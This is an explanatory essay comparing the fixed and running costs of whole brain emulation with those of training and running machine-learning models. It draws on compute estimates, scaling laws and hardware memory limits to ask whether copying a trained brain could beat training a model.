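# Copying a trained brain or training a machine: the costs of whole brain emulation and machine learning compared

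## What an emulation copies and what machine learning has to build

Whole brain emulation, informally called "uploading", is a proposed technology for running a copy of a particular brain on a computer. Engineers would scan the brain's structure in detail and use the scan to build a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. The field's main recent survey still uses the definitions in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse brain, so every figure for the cost of an emulation is an estimate.

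In machine learning, developers start with a network that can do nothing useful and train it, adjusting it over an enormous number of examples until it performs well. This training has to happen before anyone can use the system. An adult brain has already done most of its learning, so a good enough copy would start with what that brain had learned. How much that head start is worth depends on the cost of scanning the brain, turning the scan into a working model, and running the model.

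### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science. A program that emulates an old computer reproduces its processor, memory, and input and output, so that software written for the old machine runs on the new one. It does not reproduce the voltages in the old machine's circuits, because they make no difference to the software. Nobody yet knows which details of a brain an emulation can leave out.

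Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation mimics the outward results of a system, while an emulation mimics the internal causes that produce them, at some chosen level of description. They also give a formal version. Suppose a system has a state x, which changes at each step by a rule f that takes in the current inputs I, and suppose its output O depends on the state through a function g:

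x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system simulates this one if it starts from nearly the same state and gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs. It emulates the first system if it also changes state by the rule f, apart from a relabelling of the states. Brains complicate the definition because they are probably chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start grows until the two histories are unrelated. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, which a model meets if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. Such a model would do something the original brain might have done.

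*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) adopts this distinction and illustrates it with the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions and can imitate both convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation of the writer would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Recordings of what a person has said and written are cheap to collect, but they can't replace the data from inside the head that an emulation needs.

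Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons in the brain it copies. They also grade models on criteria such as the accuracy of their wiring, the variety of their cell types and the capacity for change in their synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. A model that reaches their minimum is only a candidate emulation. Researchers would have to test how faithful it is separately, by comparing its predictions with measurements of the living brain.

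The appeal of whole brain emulation rests on Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis that one can copy a brain without understanding how it works as a whole. The builders would need a database of the brain's parts and their connections, along with the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but not a theory of how the parts add up to intelligence. Much of the database would be a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that join them. A map of the wiring does not by itself show how each neuron responds, so in addition to scanning the brain, the builders would have to find the local rules and their parameters, a step called functionalization.

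### Training, inference and the units of computation

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into pre-training, in which a model learns from a broad body of text, images or other data, and post-training, which refines it for particular uses. Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the trained model is called inference.

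Researchers measure both in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers that the computer stores in a form of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, though many authors write "FLOPS" for this rate. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on computing and national power, treats the total as a stock and the rate as a flow. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s for one day, or 86,400 seconds, performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Training compute is a total, while the computing power needed to run a brain model in real time is a rate, so one can compare them only after saying how long the model runs.

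Training a neural network can take far more computation than running it once. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites figures for ResNet-152, an older image-recognition network that took roughly 10^19 FLOP to train and needs roughly 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture. It would have to classify about a billion pictures to use as much computation as its training did.

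The boundary between training and inference is less clear in practice. Developers fine-tune models after release, and some experimental methods let a model update its weights on each new piece of data before it answers. Reasoning systems also shift some of the computation from training to inference, because they generate long chains of intermediate steps before answering. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, still separates the two because anyone who holds the trained weights can copy them to any number of machines without training again, whereas each use of each copy takes fresh computation. The same reason applies to emulation.

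FLOP measure only the arithmetic a computer has to do. The computer also has to store the model and move numbers between chips quickly enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, memory and the connections between chips now limit simulations at the scale of a mammal's brain more than processing speed does.

### A brain learns while it runs

A brain learns while it is in use, with no separate training phase. Each synapse has a strength, usually summarised as a synaptic weight, which determines how much a signal from one neuron affects the next. That strength changes with the activity of the neurons it connects, over periods from milliseconds to days or longer. New synapses also grow and old ones disappear. These changes happen while the brain is seeing, talking and solving problems, so a child's brain learns through the same computation it uses to get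 through the day.

The weights of most AI systems in use today stay fixed during use and change when a developer updates them. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, describes the capacity for growth as a stark contrast between present AI systems and animals, which develop individual habits slowly and somewhat unpredictably from their own experience.

An adult brain's abilities come from two earlier processes. Evolution shaped the nervous system's layout, cell types and learning rules over hundreds of millions of years. A lifetime of experience then set the synaptic strengths that store a language, a trade and the faces of friends. Forecasters have used both processes as yardsticks for the computation needed to train a machine. The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain performs while growing up, and the evolution anchor is the computation performed by all nervous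 systems since the first neurons.

An emulation would copy the state in which these two processes left one brain, including knowledge that no one could write down, without repeating either process. But it would contain only what the scan records and the model reproduces. If the builders capture the strengths of the synapses but leave out the rules by which those strengths undergo lasting change, they get a frozen emulation, which could use what the original knew but could not learn. Both scenarios that Zanichelli and colleagues use to estimate hardware needs omit long-term changes at synapses, so the resulting emulations could form no new memories. For an employer, a frozen emulation would have much the same drawback as a model with fixed weights.

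### A functional estimate of the brain's computation

In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform. This is a functional estimate, since it concerns what the brain does and leaves open how a machine does it. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the report.

He gives most weight to a method that counts the signals arriving at synapses. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. On the estimates he finds most plausible, each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals arrive at synapses every second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires, which gives the same range for 10^11 neurons. His formula also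 includes learning and other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells. He expects these to fit within the range too, though he calls his allowance for learning a significant source of uncertainty.

Carlsmith checks the result against other approaches. One assumes that artificial networks that recognise images do a small part of the visual cortex's work, and scales up from them to the whole brain. This gives about 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) he describes some of the inputs as "very made-up". Scaling up from detailed network models of the retina gives a higher range, 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Physical limits on computing with the brain's 20 watts suggest a ceiling of about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s for standard operations, but the ceiling is not strict because the brain need not use standard operations.

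Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, that anything from 10^13 to 10^17 is plausible, and that the task has less than a 10 percent chance of requiring more than 10^21. These are the subjective estimates of a careful non-specialist trained in philosophy. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s estimates the compute needed to run a system, not what it would take to find or train one. His budgets assume that someone already has the right software, which for him includes trained models. He sets aside the question of which training or engineering process could produce it, and warns that this could prove extremely difficult even on hardware that would be ample for running the result. He compares his project to counting the bricks in an existing bridge. The count shows that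 so many bricks are enough for a bridge of that sort, but not whether fewer would do or how to build one.

Carlsmith's figure is for the computing power needed to match the brain's performance, so it isn't a direct estimate of what an emulation would need. A system that matches the brain's performance may take any shortcut that works, while an emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal dynamics at the chosen level of detail, including detail that may contribute nothing to the task. An emulation could therefore need far more computing power than Carlsmith's figure.

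### The cost equation

One equation serves for both routes:

Total cost = fixed cost + (running cost per hour × hours worked)

The fixed cost is everything spent before the first hour of work. The hours include those worked by every copy, so a thousand copies working two thousand hours each count as two million hours. This is the usual way to account for AI systems. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) separates the one-time investment in a model of a given quality from the cost of using it, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) calculates a system's lifetime computation as the sum of pre-training, post-training and deployment. An emulation fits the same scheme because it too would be a file, which its owners could copy, once it worked, without scanning the brain again.

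| | Machine learning | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | Collecting and cleaning data; pre-training; post-training and testing; research staff | Preserving and scanning a brain; reconstructing its connectome; recording living neurons; functionalization, including the computation for fitting the model; building a simulated body and surroundings |
| Running cost per hour | Inference, including intermediate reasoning; memory and links between chips; electricity | Updating neurons and synapses; memory and links between chips; electricity; running the simulated body and surroundings; lasting synaptic change, unless the emulation is frozen |

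Some costs are hard to classify. Retraining a model every few months, for example, is a recurring fixed cost. The scan of a particular brain would serve only that brain and its copies, but better microscopes and general rules of neural behaviour would serve every later emulation, so the first emulation would cost much more than the second.

When one route has the higher fixed cost and the lower running cost, there is a break-even point, the number of hours at which the two have cost the same in total. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) derives it for two language models of equal quality, and the same algebra applies here. Write F for fixed cost and r for running cost per hour, and let route A be the one that is dearer to set up and cheaper to run. Then

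break-even hours = (F_A − F_B) / (r_B − r_A)

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that A costs 1,000 to set up and 1 per hour, and B costs 100 to set up and 10 per hour. A costs 900 more to set up but 9 less per hour, so the totals are equal after 900 / 9 = 100 hours, at 1,100 each. B is cheaper for shorter jobs and A for longer ones. If one route is cheaper both to set up and to run, there is no break-even point. The calculation also assumes that an hour of work is worth the same on either route, which is a large assumption when comparing a human emulation with a language model.

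Carlsmith's figure is relevant only to the running cost. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise estimate the hardware needed to run an emulation but not to fit one, because they found no reliable basis for a general figure. The dispute over the two routes is about the size of these costs. A large saving on training would favour emulation if it exceeded the cost of scanning and functionalization, but a higher running cost would reduce the remaining saving with every hour worked.

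## The case that copying a finished brain saves the largest cost

The case for emulation starts with Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis that one can copy a brain without a theory of how the whole works. They distinguish detail knowledge, which covers how a piece of cortex is put together and how it responds to signals, from functional understanding, which would explain why the cortex is arranged that way. They think it entirely possible that neuroscientists could learn everything about the parts and still not see how the parts produce intelligence.

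They give rhythmic activity as an example. Groups of neurons sometimes fire in step, and this may help the brain combine pieces of information into one concept. The builders of an emulation would not need to know whether it does. If the rhythms arise from the properties of neurons and their networks, a correct model of those properties will produce the rhythms.

Sandberg and Bostrom say the builders would still need theories to tell them which data matter, and enough knowledge of the brain's larger-scale behaviour to test a model. How much more they would need to know depends on the model's level of detail. A model of individual molecules would rest on well-understood mechanics but take an enormous amount of computing power. A model made of a few large functional modules would take little computing power, but its builders would need a theory of the brain that nobody has. In an informal poll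 at the 2007 Oxford workshop that preceded the report, participants favoured the levels in between, from networks of spiking neurons to models that also track the concentrations of chemicals in each part of a cell.

### Porting a program without understanding it

The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared emulation to porting software, which means moving a program to a new language or machine instead of rewriting it. A programmer who understands the language a program is written in can port it without understanding the program itself. For a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of small units such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Someone with a good enough model of each unit, and a record of every unit's state and connections in one brain, could build a working copy without understanding the brain's larger organisation.

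Hanson returned to the comparison in his later book *The Age of Em*, where "em" is short for brain emulation. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, a Scientific American interview about the book, he contrasts two ways to keep using an old program: emulate the old computer, or watch the program, guess how it works, and write a new one based on that guess. A talk on the book, also called *The Age of Em*, lists the three technologies that brain emulation would need: cheap, fast parallel computers; scans of particular brains in fine spatial and chemical detail; and models of how each kind of brain cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. Hanson says none is ready, but all three could plausibly be ready within about a century.

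In the economic part of the argument, Hanson imagines an upload who is a contract lawyer. A copy of her can take on contract work as soon as somebody pays for the hardware, without having to grow up or go to law school. If no upload knows a trade, one has to learn it, but copies of that upload can then share the cost. Hanson compares this with commercial software, whose makers recover a large initial outlay by charging more for each copy than it costs them to make.

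Hanson's scenario depends on the assumption that computers would match the brain's processing power well before anyone knew how to program them with human-level intelligence. He contrasted porting a mind with designing one from scratch, but machine learning has weakened that contrast. The developers of a language model do not write out the rules of intelligence either, and they understand little about how the trained network produces its answers. Since neither route now requires a theory of intelligence, emulation's advantage has to come from avoiding the cost of learning.

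### The argument step by step

Put together, the case runs as follows.

1. An adult brain already does the kind of work that people want done.
2. The brain's physical structure holds what evolution and experience have put into it.
3. Engineers can read that structure and run a model of it on a computer.
4. Therefore nobody has to repeat the search that produced a working mind.

The search in the conclusion includes evolution and learning within one lifetime. Training a neural network is also a search, through possible settings of its weights, and a copy would most obviously save the computation that this search takes.

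Computation is only part of the saving. To train a system, a developer first has to define the task precisely enough for a computer to score the results. The Netflix Prize, a public contest in the 2000s to predict how viewers would rate films, is a small example. Entrants received a large set of training data, a measure of error to minimise, and a test on held-back data. Film rating predictions are easy to score, but choosing a number to maximise that would produce a good lawyer or scientist is much harder. A system that learns by acting also needs surroundings in which to practise. The person whose brain is copied has already had a body, a family, a school and a job, so nobody has to design substitutes for them.

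A training project can also spend a great deal and produce nothing useful. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, stresses that forecasters do not know what a given amount of computation will achieve. He recalls that the winning entry for the Netflix Prize in 2007 combined 107 separate models, because there was then no standard way to get better results by putting much more computation into a single model. Deep learning has since provided one, so the risk of failure is smaller than it was when Hanson wrote. Copying a living brain avoids this risk, because the person can demonstrate their abilities before being scanned.

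### What Moravec's forecast left out

An old forecast illustrates the difference between running a mind and producing one. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by about 2010. Extrapolating from the retina, he estimated that a human brain performs about 10^13 operations per second, and he expected supercomputers to reach that speed by then. As Yudkowsky notes, supercomputers did reach that speed in time, but human-level AI did not follow.

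In Yudkowsky's essay, an invented dialogue, a character called "Somebody" says that Moravec counted what it takes to run an intelligence and neglected what it takes to generate one. Another character, who represents Open Philanthropy, makes the same complaint about the computation needed for training. The character who speaks for Yudkowsky accepts this as one way to describe the mistake, but he thinks it relies heavily on hindsight. In 1988 a chess program could play chess once a programmer had written it, and few systems had a training phase that took thousands or millions of times as much computation as using them.

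He sees a deeper mistake in forecasting AI from biology at all, because an AI may use computation so differently from a brain that the brain's total computation is no more useful for the forecast than its power consumption of 20 watts. But Scott Alexander (2022), reviewing the dispute in *Biological Anchors*, takes the simpler point from the essay, that Moravec was wrong because he ignored training.

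In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec asks where the software for a fast computer would come from. One approach he considers is imitating nervous systems directly. He judges this very slow, partly because examining a working brain in detail is tedious, though he allows that new instruments might change that. He expects faster progress from robotics.

Moravec's 10^13 operations per second covers only the computation needed to run a system. It leaves out training, which could take an enormous amount. Yudkowsky's Open Philanthropy character proposes a brain-sized network that uses 10^16 operations per second and needs 10^13 training updates. If each update takes about as much computation as one second of running, training takes as much as running the finished system for 10^13 seconds, or about 320,000 years. Yudkowsky's own character rejects both numbers, but even without them, a forecast based on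 running alone will be far too optimistic whenever training takes many times more computation than running.

Leaving out the computation needed for training matters much less for an emulation. The strengths of the connections would come mainly from the scan, so a computer fast enough to run the model would not first need a long time to learn them. Fitting the model to measurements of living neurons would still take some computation. A forecast based on hardware alone would go wrong mostly by leaving out the microscopes, the reconstruction and the neuroscience. It might also underestimate the computation needed to run the emulation, as any functional estimate can.

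Yudkowsky's dialogue also suggests a way to think about how long emulation's advantage would last. Suppose the computation needed to produce a mind lies somewhere between the amount evolution used to invent brains, which the dialogue puts at roughly 10^43 operations, and the amount one brain uses. People who know little about learning have to search almost blindly, as evolution did, but they need less computation as they learn more. An emulation would start near the lower end of this range because it copies the result of evolution's search. Better training methods also move machine learning towards that end. The first emulation may be decades away, and how much computation it saves will depend on what training requires then, which could be much less than it requires now.

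### How well the steps hold up

We already know that an adult brain works. But a copy starts with only the abilities that some person already has, which limits what emulation can offer.

Whether the brain's structure holds what it learned in a form that a model can use is an empirical question. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the answer depends on scale separation, the assumption that at some level of detail the finer workings matter only through their overall effect. Computers have this property, but a turbulent fluid does not, so nobody can predict its large-scale motion without following the small-scale motion too. The evidence for the brain is mixed. Stimulating a single neuron can influence a sensory decision, so very small events sometimes matter. But a person can make a different decision and still have the same memories and skills, so this result does not rule out a useful level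 of detail above that of molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

Hanson thinks, on theoretical grounds, that a good enough model of each unit must exist, because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and brain states survive small disturbances. He adds that the model may be hard to find. This is a reason to think copying is possible in principle, but we can't infer from it whether copying would cost less than training.

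Reading the structure is the least proven step. One objection to the porting comparison, in a mailing-list message titled *Critical take on The Age of Em*, is that nobody knows whether the brain's many parts are all "written" in the same language. A programmer who ports old software usually has a manual for the old processor, but neuroscientists have to work out the rules from the brain itself, and if different regions and cell types follow different rules, they have to work out each set. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, inferring how neurons function from their structure alone remains an unsolved problem.

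The best test so far is a model of the fruit fly's brain. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes the model, which a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2024 and based on the wiring diagram of all the brain's roughly 140,000 neurons. The researchers fed simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons and let the activity spread. Each model neuron computed its firing rate from its inputs, the strengths of its connections, and whether they excited or inhibited it. The activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced an act of feeding and grooming.

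This is evidence that a wiring diagram contains a good deal of usable information about behaviour. But most of the virtual brain was silenced to keep it from interfering with the feeding response, and the model did not fly, socialise or learn. Feeding on sugar is also largely inborn in flies, so the experiment shows little about whether a scan can recover what an individual animal has learned, which is what an employer would be paying for in a copy of a trained lawyer.

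The fly model also weakens the claim that emulation avoids collecting data. Schons says the central challenge, even for worms and flies, is getting enough data to set the neurons' parameters correctly. He compares this with language models, which had to take in the whole internet before they became useful, and expects brain models to need far more biological data than exists today. An emulation project would need recordings from living neurons instead of billions of pages of text, and those recordings are much harder to obtain.

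Whether a computer could run the model once it exists is a further empirical question. Sandberg and Bostrom separately list the assumption that a practical computer can simulate the brain at whatever level of detail proves necessary.

If all of this holds, no one has to search for a working mind again. The builders would still have to search for the right level of detail and the right parameters, and they could fail. Hanson expects that most "proto-uploads", models not quite good enough to count as uploads, would go crazy or attempt suicide because they would get important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion. Emulation would therefore replace the risk of a failed training run with the risk of a failed model, and the first copies might lack the original brain's known abilities.

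### A skilled adult or a brain that has to grow up

The argument also assumes that the builders copy a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish two kinds of emulation. A species-generic emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and has a normal human capacity to learn. An individual emulation resembles one brain more than any other and keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. They suggest that someone who knew an animal should be able to recognise its emulation.

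Only an emulation of a specific person would start with both what evolution provided and what that person had learned. A generic brain model would lack the lifetime of experience, so it would have to grow up. If that took twenty years of continuous running, the model would run for about 175,000 hours before doing any paid work.

Copying makes that figure less important, because only one generic model has to be raised. A thousand copies of the resulting adult, each working 2,000 hours a year, would work two million hours in their first year, so the upbringing would add less than 10 percent to that year's computation. The other savings from starting with a finished brain are harder to match. Someone would have to provide a body, carers and a school, real or simulated, and decide what the child should learn, with no guarantee of how the child would turn out. Running the model faster would not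 shorten its upbringing and training in proportion. Hanson points out that a fast upload could read books quickly, but that people learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues, who at first would be humans working at ordinary speed.

Copying a particular person and training a generic brain model also require different things from neuroscience. To copy a lawyer, the builders have to recover the particular synaptic strengths that hold her knowledge of the law. They could leave out lasting synaptic change, and the frozen emulation could still draft a contract. A generic model could start with synaptic strengths typical of a newborn human, because experience would adjust them, but its learning rules would have to keep working through twenty simulated years.

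## The case that running costs matter more than saved training

The opposing case is that an emulation of any brain would need far more hardware than a trained model, so the extra running cost would soon use up the savings on training.

### A cost paid once

A trained model's one-off cost is large, but it is shared among all the users. According to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, by the research institute Epoch AI, OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. That covers experiments as well as final training runs. If people use the resulting models for a billion hours, $9 billion adds $9 to the cost of each hour, and at ten billion hours it adds 90 cents.

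Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* contains a simple model of this advantage. Developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. Let T be the computation spent on training and I the computation spent on running copies. The model assumes that doubling I doubles the output, because it pays for twice as many copies. It also assumes that a developer can divide T by some factor x, multiply I by x^c, and get the same output as before. Together these assumptions imply

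output ∝ I × T^c

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At c = 1, a company that doubles both T and I gets four times the output. The exchange works only over a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so these increasing returns eventually stop.

The owners of an emulation would have no T to increase. With twice as many chips, they could run twice as many emulations and get twice the output. They could still write better simulation software, but AI developers can improve their software too.

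The trade-off between training and running computation also limits the value of free training. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized* quotes the main finding of Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, which is that developers who can exchange one for the other do best to spend similar amounts on each. Training is then about half of a developer's total cost, so a rival who got the same abilities without training would come out ahead only if its running cost were less than about twice the developer's.

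### Trading training against inference

Developers can also choose, within limits, how to divide the cost between training and use. The usual starting point is the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that researchers at DeepMind fitted to about 400 training runs. It predicts a language model's loss L, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The inputs are the number of parameters N, which are mostly the model's weights, and the number of tokens D in its training data, a token being a word or a piece of one:

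L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. A larger model or more data lowers the loss, and training takes the least compute to reach a given loss when N and D grow in roughly equal proportion. This calculation leaves out the compute needed to run the model after training.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, hold the loss fixed and look for the cheapest way to train a model and then serve it. Training takes about 6N FLOP per token and inference about 2N, so they minimise

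6 × N × D + 2 × N × D_inf

where D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process in its lifetime. A smaller model lowers the inference term, but it needs more data to reach the same loss.

In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a Chinchilla-style model with 30 billion parameters and expects to process 10^13 tokens. A model with 13.6 billion parameters, trained on 2.84 times as much data, uses the least total computation. Training takes about 29 percent more computation, but inference falls by 55 percent, from 6 × 10^23 to 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and the total falls by 28 percent. The gain is small when the model is used little. For the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model and 10^11 tokens of use, the best choice still has 6 billion parameters. The developer also has to forecast demand before training starts.

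Sardana and colleagues tested how long extra training data keeps helping by training 47 models on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling across the whole range, although only their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, reached the top of it. At the extremes, the loss fell more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary training runs would predict. Commercial developers already use extra training data in this way. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, far more than the Chinchilla law recommends.

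Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, compare several techniques for trading computation in training against computation in use. They expect that for most tasks a developer can cut the computation per use at least tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more in training. Conversely, long reasoning, or producing many answers and keeping the best, can make up for less training. For most language tasks, they expect a tenfold saving in training computation to require 10 to 100 times more computation per use.

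The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares reasoning models on GPQA-diamond, a set of hard science questions. To score 70 percent, one group of models needed 111,300 tokens, while models with a tenth of the training computation needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many.

Long reasoning raises the running cost of machine learning, which makes the comparison less one-sided. But developers who expect long reasoning also have a stronger incentive to build small models. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends the scaling laws to models that answer each question several times. On eight tasks, the most compute-efficient design was a much smaller model trained on much more data than the standard laws recommend, and this remained true after post-training. Some of the extra inference may not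 be a running cost. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) distinguishes inference that serves customers from inference that a lab uses to train its next system, and the second kind belongs to the fixed cost.

The builders of an emulation can't choose a brain a tenth of the size and train it for longer, because the brain they copy fixes the number of neurons and synapses. They would have to start with the trained brain at full size and then look for parts to leave out.

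### Counting the operations

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain at each level of detail. Their estimates, which rise with the detail, include 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons, 10^18 for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for a model of the electrical activity inside each cell, and 10^30 for one that tracks the distribution of protein complexes.

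Zanichelli and colleagues concentrate on the models that neuroscientists use for large networks. Of these, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs the least computation, at 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond. It adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. A Hodgkin–Huxley neuron also models the channels through which charged atoms enter and leave the cell, and needs from a few hundred to well over a thousand FLOP per millisecond. Simulating every atom is infeasible, because such simulations usually cover less than a few millionths of a second.

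The hardware estimates cover two versions of the brain. The simpler one uses integrate-and-fire neurons. The more detailed one uses Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, each divided into five compartments so that its branches can do some computing of their own. Its synapses can also strengthen or weaken for a few seconds after use. In both versions, the computer updates every neuron and synapse 10,000 times a second.

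The costs per neuron and per synapse come from the data tables that Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repository*, released with their report. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the online forum LessWrong, does the multiplication for the more detailed version:

| | Number | FLOP per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
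| Neurons | 86 billion | 345 | 10,000 | 3.0 × 10^17 |
| Synapses | 170 trillion | 8 | 10,000 | 1.36 × 10^19 |
| Total | | | | about 1.4 × 10^19 |

The synapses account for 98 percent of the total, and nobody knows exactly how many a human brain has. The total would be 4.1 × 10^18 with 47.8 trillion synapses, the number in one human-scale simulation. Even with a more detailed neuron model, with a hundred compartments per neuron instead of five, the neurons would take less than half as much computation as the synapses.

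A web summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) rounds the requirement for emulating a human brain to 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes). The true requirement could be higher, because the estimates in both the summary and the full report leave out glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole regions.

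### Why memory limits the hardware

A computer's peak speed may overstate how fast it could run a brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues compare their estimate of the computing power needed with Colossus, a cluster that xAI built from 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. They put the cluster's theoretical peak at over 10^20 FLOP/s, which appears to be enough. That works out at 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, which an H100 reaches only in its tensor cores, units that multiply dense blocks of numbers. A neural network consists mostly of such multiplications, but a brain's wiring is sparse and irregular, with each neuron receiving signals through about two thousand synapses from a few of the 86 billion cells.

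An emulation would therefore have to use the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, which reach 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. Even if every chip sustained that speed, the more detailed model would need about 209,000 H100s to run in real time, twice as many as the original Colossus had.

The chips would run below full speed because they would spend most of their time waiting for data. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes and the computer reads all 170 trillion of them 10,000 times a second, it has to move 2.7 × 10^19 bytes every second. An H100 reads about 3 × 10^12 bytes a second from its memory, so the computer would need nine million chips. The memo's appendix assumes that clever placement of the data could cut this tenfold, to 900,000.

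Language models have a milder form of the same problem, because a server can fetch a weight from memory once and apply it to requests from many users. In an emulation, each synapse has its own changing state, so each fetch is used for only one update of about eight operations.

The gap between arithmetic and memory has been growing for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has tripled every two years, while memory speed has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of links between chips by 1.4. They also report that El Capitan, a current American supercomputer, has about 42,400 times the arithmetic speed that Japan's Earth Simulator had in 2004, but only 540 times the memory.

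Most of the data movement in a brain simulation is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire 1 to 5 times a second, so more than 99.9 percent of the updates to a typical synapse happen when no signal has arrived. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it, using a formula to calculate how its state has changed since the last signal.

Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to reduce the computation by several orders of magnitude. That seems too hopeful for the more detailed human model, because its Hodgkin–Huxley neurons change continuously and still need regular updates. Those updates alone take 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so the total can't fall by more than a factor of about 47.

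Event-driven updating does not reduce the memory needed, because the computer has to keep every synapse ready for use, whether or not a signal ever arrives. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes, which would fill the fast memory of 34,000 H100s.

### An estimate in chips and dollars

The LessWrong memo uses these quantities to estimate that a real-time emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s or their equivalent, which would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour at $2 per chip per hour. Its central estimate is 20,000 chips and $40,000 an hour.

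The memo's author wrote it with help from Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model. According to a note at the top, the author came up with the ideas and heavily edited the main text, but Claude wrote most of the appendices. The detailed hardware calculation is in one of those appendices, so its inputs need checking one by one.

| Input | Value in the memo | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per neuron and synapse | 3.45 million and 80,000 FLOP/s | Data tables of Zanichelli and colleagues |
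| Memory before any allowance for learning | 2.7 petabytes | Within Zanichelli and colleagues' range of 1 to 3 petabytes |
| Computation per arriving signal | about 100 FLOP | The appendix's own count of operations; no published figure |
| Overall gain from event-driven updates | 10 to 50 times | A judgement; published tests cover networks on a single GPU |
| Saving from removing weak synapses | 2 to 10 times less memory | A guess that nobody has tested on a detailed brain model |
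| Price of a chip | $2 an hour | A cloud rental rate, given without a source |

The best-supported inputs are those that determine the model's size. The appendix starts from 2.7 petabytes, roughly doubles the memory so that the emulation can learn, then saves about a third by storing many values in 16 bits instead of 32. That leaves 3.5 petabytes, or about 40,000 chips and $80,000 an hour. The central estimate of $40,000 also assumes that the builders remove weak synapses, which is the least tested step in the calculation. According to the appendix, the values involved in learning may have to stay at 32 bits. The emulation would then need 4.5 petabytes and 56,000 chips, at more than $110,000 an hour.

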